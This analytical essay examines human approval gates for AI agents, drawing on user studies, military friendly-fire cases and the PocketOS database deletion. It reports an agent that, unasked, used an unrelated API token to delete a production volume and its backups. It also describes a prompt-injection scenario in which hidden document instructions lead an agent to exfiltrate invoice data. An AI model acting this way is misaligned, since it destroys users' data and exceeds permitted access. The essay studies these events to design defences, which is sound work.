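Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested another way to reduce prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. The second was asked only about actions that an AI model had not already allowed. The third first set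 a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who were asked about every action. Most rule-setters chose "ask" for nearly everything (114 of 140 rules), and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. They felt as much in control as the other participants did.

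It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger. Some of the approvals may also have been sincere, since no real money was at stake and a helpful extra is sometimes welcome. But the experiment is good evidence that people do not automatically pay more attention to each prompt when they see fewer of them.

Which prompts remain matters more than how many. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached the same conclusion in a simulation with assumed fatigue. A calculation with figures used earlier shows why. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and 0.8% of actions are irreversible. Someone who approves everything sees one dangerous request in 1,000. If the gate asks only about irreversible actions, and all the dangerous ones are among them, the share becomes:

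*0.001 / 0.008 = 0.125*

One request in eight would then be dangerous, and the research on rare targets suggests people would look much harder. A gate that sorts badly could instead remove the dangerous requests from the approver's screen and leave the harmless ones.

### Showing the consequences

A prompt could also describe what will happen instead of showing only the command. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

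Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The simplest had a short description of the action, and the second added its technical details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from the full invoice data.

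| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With technical details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the simplest prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though unsafe requests were common and reviewing was their only task. The missing information probably explains this, because rarity and fatigue can't account for it.

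Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the combined effect also didn't help people catch violations that depended on a link across several earlier steps. They let through 7 of 30 with each of the two fuller prompts. These prompts took about twice as long to answer as the simplest one, which is fine for four requests a day but not for 400.

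A stated consequence can also mislead approvers if it is wrong. If the software traces the file wrongly and reports that it contains only totals, the approver is told that the request is safe. Hossain and colleagues did not test wrong summaries, and they recommend doing so next. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, which would be useful for the same reasons and carry the same risk.

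### Asking for a reason

A gate could require the approver to type a reason before the action goes ahead. There is little direct evidence that this helps with AI agents. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective measures against automation bias get people to engage critically with the machine's advice and verify it independently, and writing a reason might do that. But approvers can also type a stock phrase such as "needed for the task", and after enough repetitions they may do so without thinking.

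It would be better to require a fact that the approver has to look up. For example, before a database is deleted, the gate could require the approver to enter how many customers it contains, then check the answer against the live system. Someone who expected an empty test copy and found 40,000 customers would probably stop. Merely slowing people down is less promising, because in visual search, a forced delay before answering did not cure the tendency to miss rare targets.

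### Planting test requests

Because real threats are rare, airports test baggage screeners with fake ones. Software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterward that it was a test. Screeners who miss too many have to take further training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and one image in ten contained a T. The researchers added 50 images with known targets to a block of 250 ordinary ones and told participants after each added image whether they had been right. People then missed fewer of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the feedback mattered less than the impression that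 targets were more common.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. A company that planted only dangerous deletions might make its staff better at spotting those, but not payments to the wrong account. The method has also done less well in other studies. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

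Nobody seems to have shown yet that planted requests make people better at approving agents' actions. Anthropic's study planted one request per person to measure their performance, and didn't test whether they improved afterward. It did show that a planted request can be harmless, because the software can change what the approver sees without changing what would run. Planted requests still take time to review, though. In Becker's experiment, one image in six was planted, and that proportion would be a lot to ask of a busy developer.

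### Measuring approvers

Approval software can easily record how often each approver refuses a request and how long they take, but these figures can't show whether the approver catches dangerous actions. Suppose two approvers each see 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and each refuses 30. The first refuses nine of the dangerous requests and the second refuses one. Both refuse 3% of all requests, but the first misses 10% of the dangerous ones and the second misses 90%.

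Review times have a similar weakness. Someone who approves a long command half a second after it appears almost certainly hasn't read it, so very short times are worth investigating, but longer times are weaker evidence of how carefully someone reviewed. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the plain log took longer than those who saw the combined effect, and approved somewhat more unsafe requests.

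People can also check diligently and still miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Asking approvers how confident they are is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they catch defects.

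Planted requests are the most direct way to estimate a miss rate, because the company knows which ones are dangerous. But if an approver catches 3 of 20 dangerous requests, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so a company would have to combine results from many approvers before drawing conclusions. It should also plant some harmless requests that look alarming. Otherwise the best scores may go to staff who refuse everything unfamiliar, and their colleagues will soon find a way around them.

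## What happens to approval when time is short?

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though nobody was hurrying them. Time pressure makes careful approval even harder, and it can have three causes. A real threat, such as an approaching missile, may set a deadline. The reviewers may have more requests than they can handle. Or a commander or manager may have chosen a fast pace for its advantages. The right remedy depends on the cause, because an organization can hire more reviewers or slow its own pace, but it can't delay a missile.

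### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the ship was pursuing them in Iranian waters, so it had created part of the pressure itself.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. It found that seven minutes and eight seconds passed between the first radar contact and the missiles' impact. Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command,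 judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

| | What the captain heard | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | An F-14 fighter | Nothing, because the system could not identify types |
| Identification signal | A military code | Only a civilian code, throughout the flight |
| Altitude | Falling | Rising, to 12,950 feet when the first missile left |
| Route | Turning into an attack position | Inside a civilian air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from its center |

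The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had set his signal reader to the area around Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airport where the flight began, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so a military plane on the ground could have answered instead. After he announced the code, several crew members were convinced that the airliner was an F-14.

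The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain, because the petty officer who made them had a display showing the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused distance with altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected.

The captain's main adviser on air threats passed these reports on without looking at his own display, which also showed the correct altitude. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, but he could have checked the altitude with a glance. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate had judged the aircraft harmless.

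The crew of the Vincennes also asked the admiral in charge of the task force whether he agreed with engaging the aircraft. He did, provided that they warned it first. He had no usable live data from the ship and no time to verify what the crew told him, so his approval added authority but no information.

The aircraft did not answer the warnings, and the crew took its silence as a sign of hostility. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to listen to the international distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

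Rogers had said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. At roughly 380 knots, this gained him:

*10 / 380 × 60 = 1.6 minutes*

Waiting showed restraint, but nobody used the time to check the altitude.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been closing on a ship in the middle of a gunfight.

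Crowe accepted that nobody can double-check every report in battle. But he recommended that senior officers confirm the important ones, especially those that change the situation just before firing. An approver with one minute to review an agent's action should likewise use it to check the fact most likely to change the decision. For a deletion, this is usually whether the agent has selected the right object.

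### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several causes of the shootdown. The jet's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The missile battery lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft, and its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The classification criteria covered radar-seeking missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. American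 investigators found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

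*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts 11 engagements in total, so the two mistakes mean that 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needed this figure, because it measures how often the system was wrong when it had identified a target. The error rate across all 41,000 flights was about one in 20,000, which makes the system sound much more reliable. An approver for an AI agent likewise lacks the figure they need if a company reports only that 99.99% of the agent's actions are harmless.

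The board recommended giving operators more control. That isn't enough by itself, because on the Vincennes, in the Strait of Hormuz, crew members relayed false information while the instruments were right. But a general rule to trust the machine would have failed over Kuwait.

### More requests than reviewers can handle

A crew with one minute can do little about its deadline, but an organization can predict a shortage of reviewers. The number it needs at any moment is:

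*reviewers = requests per hour × minutes per request / 60*

If a force reviews 1,000 targets in a day for 20 minutes each, the work takes about 333 hours, which requires 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If each target needs two independent reviews, the force needs twice as many people.

A large military has this many people, but the reviewers need the right expertise. One civilian-harm specialist could review 24 of the 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day. Central Command reportedly had one such specialist left when the war with Iran began. The ten it had previously employed could have reviewed 240 in the same time.

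The average pace in Iran was lower. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reported more than 11,000 targets struck by March 28, or about 380 a day over 29 days. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would still take about 127 hours a day.

In theory, faster reviews would eliminate the shortage. At the disputed 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza, one officer could review 1,000 targets in less than six hours. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey also discuss a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, a 20-minute review would take 36 seconds. They object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The effect on the review also depends on which work the software takes over. If it only gathers maps and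 records, the reviewer has more time to think, but if it also writes the conclusion, the reviewer may have little to do except agree.

If a company's agents send 100 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to review, reviewers have 200 minutes of work every hour. The company needs four reviewers on duty at all times, or 12 across three shifts. With three on duty, they can review 90 requests an hour and fall behind by ten. After eight hours, 80 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 53 minutes. A single reviewer would have to decide each request in 36 seconds to keep up.

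The company can hire a fourth reviewer or stop requiring human review of harmless requests. It can also limit how many requests its agents may send, so that the number of reviewers determines how fast the agents work. A limit is unpopular because it gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive. But without one, the reviewers will probably read less of each request, without anyone having decided that they should.

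### A pace that someone chose

In a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that fast targeting gives US forces a military advantage because they can disable Iranian capabilities before Iran can rebuild them.

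That is a good reason to hurry with a mobile missile launcher. It is a weaker reason with a fixed naval base that had been on file for years, such as the one in Minab, although commanders may want to hit many sites at once to keep the advantage of surprise. It helps to ask what would be lost by delaying a particular strike by a day. If the delay would matter for only 50 of 1,000 targets, the other 950 could go through a slower review.

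Managers can ask the same question about an agent's actions. Deleting old files to save $40 a month in storage fees can almost always wait until tomorrow, even if the project plan schedules it for today. People at the bottom of an organization can easily mistake a chosen pace for a real deadline, because they experience both as an order to finish quickly.

### Should people decide before the crisis?

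In *Designing Lethal Decisions* (2026), management professor Michael Santoro argues that a last-moment human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest. He says that an operator in a crisis has the same incomplete information as the AI system, less ability to process it, and more stress. The article is a personal opinion piece published by the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Santoro gives the example of a report that connects a threat with a white van. Soldiers who see a white van have to judge from its movements, timing and surroundings whether it is dangerous. Defenders of human control say that nobody can write such judgment down. Santoro answers that if the clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers could in principle put them into a model. If they aren't, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

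He adds that any method has to balance missed threats against attacks on innocent people. How much of each to accept is a question of law and policy, so leaders should settle it in advance. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also argues that approval at the final moment comes too late, because the algorithms may have made many important decisions by then.

Santoro argues that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too new for one person with seconds to decide. This is a fair reply to a possible objection that combat is too varied for advance rules, but it assumes that someone or something has to decide at once. If there is time to wait, the best response to an unfamiliar situation may be to hold the action until more information arrives.

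The Vincennes case supports Santoro's view of stress, but the Patriot case is harder to reconcile with it. The Tornado's crew died largely because of decisions people had made calmly and in advance. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. The Army kept the same logic for Patriot, which it used in skies full of friendly aircraft.

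Advance rules also depend on information that goes out of date. A rule that permits strikes on naval bases won't protect a school that the record still describes as part of one. Brian Hudson, in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, adds that AI can spread bad information faster. Santoro could reply that a last-minute approver reading the same record would have made the same mistake, which is probably true of Minab.

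Separating policy from facts makes the dispute easier to settle. People should decide early how much risk to accept, which actions to forbid and who may make exceptions, because they will decide these things badly in a hurry. But someone or something has to check the facts just before the action, because they may have changed. For example, a company can decide in January that no agent may delete a database with customers in it, and a program can count the customers just before each deletion.

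Santoro still wants people to watch for signs that the whole system is failing, but Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. After the shootdowns, a general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Santoro's proposal therefore needs automatic alarms, such as one that goes off when an agent deletes ten times as many files as usual.

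Others would keep a person in each decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal engagement decisions, and argues that this would help preserve military effectiveness. Such a law could guarantee that someone has the power to stop a strike, but that power is of little use without information, as the admiral's approval of firing on Flight 655 shows.

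### What an agent should do at 3 a.m.

Companies face similar choices about agents that work while their staff are asleep. Suppose an agent detects at 3 a.m. that the disk behind an online shop will be full in 40 minutes, after which the shop can't take orders. It asks to delete the oldest log files, but the engineer responsible doesn't answer.

| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| Refuse if nobody answers | The logs survive, but the shop stops taking orders at 3:40 |
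| Proceed if nobody answers | The agent deletes the logs, which may include the only record of a disputed payment |
| Holding period | The agent hides the logs but keeps them for a week, so the disk still fills up |
| Advance approval with limits | The agent adds up to 200 gigabytes of disk space, as the owner agreed in March |
| Reversible stopgap | The agent moves the logs to another disk |
| Emergency path | An engineer on night duty approves the deletion alone, and a colleague reviews it in the morning |
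| Halt after a serious error | The agent can't delete anything if a similar agent recently deleted the wrong files |

#### Refusing or proceeding

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fired only if an operator authorized it, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. An operator who failed to act because they were confused or looking elsewhere would therefore prevent an attack in semi-automatic mode but allow it in automatic mode.

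Proceeding without an answer makes sense only if waiting would cost more than the expected loss from acting. Using the earlier figures of one wrong action in 1,000 and a possible loss of $200,000, the expected loss is $200. An hour's delay rarely costs a company that much, though it might during an outage at a busy shop. The real threshold is probably higher, because actions that reach an approval gate are more likely to be wrong than average.

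Proceeding by default also turns a shortage of reviewers into automatic approval. For the three reviewers who fall behind by ten requests an hour, the wait would reach ten minutes after an hour and a half. If requests go ahead after ten minutes without an answer, about ten an hour would then proceed unread. If requests are refused by default, the same shortage leads to complaints, which are more likely to get a fourth reviewer hired.

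Refusal should therefore be the default for irreversible actions when an approver doesn't reply in time. The approver may be asleep or may never have seen the request, so silence is weak evidence of approval. It was also weak evidence of hostile intent in 1988, when the pilot of Iran Air Flight 655 didn't answer radio warnings from the USS Vincennes and the ship shot the airliner down.

#### Holding periods

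A delay helps if new information is likely to arrive. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Instead of letting an agent delete something immediately, a company can put it on hold, making it inaccessible for a set period before deleting it. Suppose there is a 50% chance each day that someone notices a missing database. A one-day hold would catch half of the mistaken deletions, and a five-day hold would catch 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The database must be unavailable during the hold, because people won't notice the loss of something they can still use. Even then, people may take months to notice the loss of a database that the company uses only for its annual tax return.

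After it shot down the Tornado, the Army improvised a hold. Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18.

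The officer either did not know or did not remember that "ready" would also mean "fire." An agent's controls can have the same defect. If a manager pauses an agent after an error and later presses "resume" to look at its work, 40 queued deletions may run immediately. Ending a pause should cancel queued irreversible actions or send each of them back for approval.

#### Advance approval and stopgaps

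Advance approval is useful for emergencies that a company can foresee. The shop's owner could decide beforehand that the agent may add disk space and restart two named servers, but must ask before doing anything else. The company should base these limits on its own systems, because the Patriot criteria failed partly by covering every radar-seeking missile in the world. Like any other approval, this one needs an expiry date.

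When damage is already under way, a reversible stopgap is usually better than a permanent step. An agent that suspects fraud can freeze a payment without canceling the customer's account, and one that finds a runaway service can pause it without deleting it. This gives a person time to decide on the permanent step. But pausing a service may lose unsaved data or a night's orders, and a hospital may not be able to pause some systems at all, so someone has to check in advance that the stopgap is reversible.

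### Why emergency paths fill up with ordinary requests

Some emergencies will not fit any rule written beforehand, so most approval systems need a faster path. The danger is that people will use it for ordinary work.

In Syria, troops in life-threatening situations could call in airstrikes without the usual review by lawyers and analysts. By late 2018, one American unit, Task Force 9, was claiming self-defense for about 80% of the strikes it called in, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines. The figure comes from an Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes and spoke to the New York Times for a 2021 investigation, which is quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

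Most of the claims may still have been true, because partner forces closer to the fighting may have been in danger. JusticeInfo's *US says Syria airstrike investigated by NYT 'legitimate'* reports that Central Command defended a 2019 strike near Baghuz as legitimate self-defense. The New York Times said the strike killed about 70 civilians. But commanders sometimes refused strikes that failed the normal requirements, so a unit had a strong reason to prefer the process in which nobody would refuse.

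The FBI had a similar problem with "exigent letters," which its agents used to get telephone records quickly. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010) describes one that claimed an emergency and promised the proper legal papers by the end of the next business day. The papers came more than two months later. An assistant director told the inspector general's office that "there was never a timeout period to any of this" in which to check compliance. The office had begun the review because of findings in two of its earlier reports (Fine, *Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, 2010).

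People send ordinary requests through emergency paths because those paths are faster and because the requester usually also decides whether the request is an emergency. The requester saves time, while any harm from the missing review may fall on others. A false claim of emergency is hard to disprove later, since the requester can say the situation looked urgent at the time.

Even if most people are honest, false emergency claims can outnumber real ones. Suppose a company gets 100 requests a day, two of them real emergencies, and one in ten of the other 98 requesters claims an emergency to save time. Of the roughly 12 requests on the emergency path, only two, or 17%, are real. The engineer on night duty will learn that most emergency claims are false, and may examine the next real one less carefully.

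A company can make the faster approval path less attractive by automatically scheduling a review of every use for the next working day. If each review takes 20 minutes, 12 uses in a day create four hours of work, and that daily workload also shows that the normal path is too slow. A team that doesn't supply its reasons should lose access to the faster path until it does. Without that consequence, the review can become an unkept promise, like the FBI's promise to supply papers by the next business day.

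The emergency path should also permit less than the normal one. It usually needs to allow only temporary fixes, since very few emergencies require a permanent deletion. It should keep any automatic check that takes less than a second, such as comparing the object with the protected-object list. The agent should not be able to declare an emergency itself, because an agent trying to finish a task may treat every refusal as a reason to declare one. A person on duty or a measured condition, such as a full disk, should trigger the emergency path instead.

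### Stopping after a serious error

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. If there were credible evidence of grave harm to civilians, the rule would suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. He takes the idea from software teams, which often give a service an "error budget." A service that is meant to work 99.9% of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails for longer, the team stops releasing new features until it has fixed the cause.

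A budget measured in minutes suits small failures that users can tolerate. For irreversible errors, a company might set the budget at one error. If an agent deleted a protected database, every agent with the same model and settings would lose the ability to delete, but could still read files and suggest changes.

Patriot's history shows both the case for a halt and the risk of one. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. He calls it lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. A narrower halt might have kept the defense against missiles during an investigation, but it would have been hard to define because in both shootdowns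 the system had reported an enemy missile that wasn't there.

Most companies can halt their agents with much less disruption, because employees can delete files by hand for a week. It is harder to get people to admit that an error was serious enough to require a halt. If reporting a mistake stops everyone's agents before a deadline, a team may restore the data and say nothing. The system's logs should therefore trigger the halt wherever possible, and someone without a stake in the deadline should decide when the agents may start again.

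## Would these gates have prevented a real accident with an AI agent?

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that the company could see. Within days, the founder and the hosting company published accounts detailed enough to test the safeguards step by step.

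### What the agent did

The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS hosted its database with Railway, a cloud provider. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

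The agent needed an API token, which is a password for programs, to send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a single request to delete a volume, identified only by its ID. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live customer data, without asking for confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused the mistake. A shared ID is at least technically possible. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in a particular environment, so one ID may cover both the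 staging copy and the live one.

Some later reports got the basic facts wrong. The agent used a Railway token that Crane had created to manage the company's web domains, but Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that it used an AWS key and then went looking for the backups. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token gave access to everything in the account. The command that Crane and Abdelwahab both published supports this, because it sends the token in a format that, according to Railway's *Public API*, does not work for tokens limited to one environment. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so the same request deleted them and the agent didn't need to look for them.

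Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic," but Anthropic only supplied the model. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists the companies separately. Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then, Crane's customers were working again from a three-month-old backup.

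Crane spent that Saturday helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars. On April 27 he wrote that Railway had recovered the data, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Railway could therefore reverse the loss, but Crane could not restore the data himself and did not know for three days whether anyone could.

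### The gate as a procedure

The safeguards from the earlier sections fit together into one procedure for deletions:

1. **Classify the action.** The harness treats every deletion as irreversible, along with any request it does not recognize.
2. **Check the live system.** A fixed program looks up the object's permanent ID in every environment. It records what uses the object, when its data last changed and what else would disappear with it. If the object belongs to an environment outside the task, the program blocks the deletion.
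3. **Consult the lists.** The program blocks the deletion if the ID is on the protected-object list. If the object is on the list of things the agent may delete, step 5 does not apply.
4. **Get an independent check.** A second model compares the deletion with the user's request and the facts from step 2, without reading the agent's explanation.
5. **Ask the owner.** The prompt names the object and everything that would disappear with it. An approval covers one attempt on that object within ten minutes.
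6. **Hold the object.** The object and its backups become unavailable for 48 hours before the final deletion, and the owner receives an email with a link to restore them. The agent cannot shorten the hold.
7. **Review the result.** On the next working day, someone examines every blocked or reversed deletion and corrects the record or rule behind the mistake.

If a step can't get an answer, the deletion waits.

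### Replaying the accident

The table below treats each step as if all the earlier ones had let the request through. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | Information available | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The text of the request, which includes "volumeDelete" | No, but the other steps depend on it | Under a second |
| Live check | Railway's records of the project's volumes | Very probably | About 2 seconds |
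| Lists | The volume's ID | Yes, if PocketOS had listed the volume | Under a second |
| Independent check | Crane's request and the agent's commands | Probably | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Owner's approval | The facts from the live check | Probably, if the prompt showed them | A minute or two, plus the wait for an answer |
| Hold | The failure of the live service, and an email | No, but Crane could have reversed it | None for the agent |
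| Review | The logs | No | Perhaps an hour the next working day |

A harness that classifies commands by checking a list of dangerous ones might have let the request through, even though it contained the word "delete." The agent sent it with curl, a general-purpose program for web requests that developers routinely use for harmless things. This is why the procedure also covers requests that the harness doesn't recognize. Cursor's written instructions had a similar gap. The rule that the agent quoted afterward prohibits destructive *git* commands, and deleting a volume isn't one.

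For the live check, the program could have used Railway's queries, which list a project's volumes and describe a volume in a given environment. It would have found that a task in staging was about to delete a volume in production, the live environment. However, a program that looked only in staging might have found a test copy under the same ID and approved the deletion. Checking for a recent backup could also have misled the program, because the backups were in the volume that the agent was about to delete.

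The protected-object list would have worked only if it contained the volume's ID, since the agent's request didn't include a name. PocketOS would presumably have listed its main database if it had kept such a list.

In the independent check, a second model could have flagged the deletion without information about which environment the volume belonged to, because Crane had asked for a routine task that didn't include deleting a volume. It could also have flagged the agent's search for a token in unrelated files. But it might still have missed the problem, as Anthropic's reviewer sometimes did with real overeager actions.

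Whether the owner's approval would have helped depends on the prompt. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to require his approval before running commands. If he had seen only a line of code containing a long ID, he might well have approved it, like most of Anthropic's testers. A prompt reading "This deletes the live customer database and all its backups" would have been very hard to approve by accident. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The text message is the better idea, because an agent can type a name as easily as a person can. Railway's command-line tool can also prompt for confirmation, but its "--yes" option normally skips this step.

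The hold would have caused an outage, since the live service couldn't have used a frozen volume. But Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would probably have used the link in the email almost immediately. PocketOS was also lucky that its customers work on Saturdays. A 48-hour hold that begins on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company that closes for the weekend might not discover the loss until Monday, after the hold has ended. Counting the hold in working days would be safer.

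A review after this deletion would have come too late, but a review of an earlier one might have prevented it. On April 13, eleven days before the accident, another customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same type of request. In the thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether the data could be recovered. A Railway employee answered that deletions made on the company's website had a 48-hour recovery window, but that requests sent directly by programs bypassed it. The employee treated this as documented behavior, and the thread eventually closed automatically. If Railway had treated the earlier deletion as a near miss and extended the recovery window to those requests that week, Crane would have had a way to undo the later one.

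### One change would have been enough

The 48-hour hold alone would have saved the data. Railway already had one for deletions made through its website, and Abdelwahab had promoted it in an earlier post. After the accident, Railway extended the hold to requests from programs, which it announced on May 1 in *Changelog #0288* (2026). A staff member gave sungkhum the same explanation in the company forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

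The hold has a big advantage over the other steps because it is in Railway's system. It applies whichever token or program the agent uses, and nobody has to recognize the mistake in advance. A gate in the harness protects only against commands that pass through it. If the same agent had run in another tool on the same laptop, it could have found the same token.

Railway's narrower tokens would probably not have prevented the deletion. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers, and Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, including one for a single environment. But Crane needed the token to manage domains, presumably those of the live service. A token limited to the live environment would probably still have allowed the agent to delete the live volume. He needed a token that could only change domains, and Railway's documentation lists none among those that customers can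 create on its website. Keeping the token off the laptop would have prevented the deletion, but Crane did not know the token was dangerous.

The live check is the best single step for preventing both the outage and the data loss. It would have stopped the request in about two seconds if it had covered curl commands and searched every environment.

Several parts of the gate would have added nothing in this case. The request already named only one object, so limiting the approval to one object would have changed nothing. The ten-minute expiry would not have mattered because the agent acted immediately. The protected-object list would have blocked the deletion a second time, after the live check had found that the volume was in production. These parts are meant for other cases, such as an agent that reuses an old approval or has a legitimate task in the live environment.

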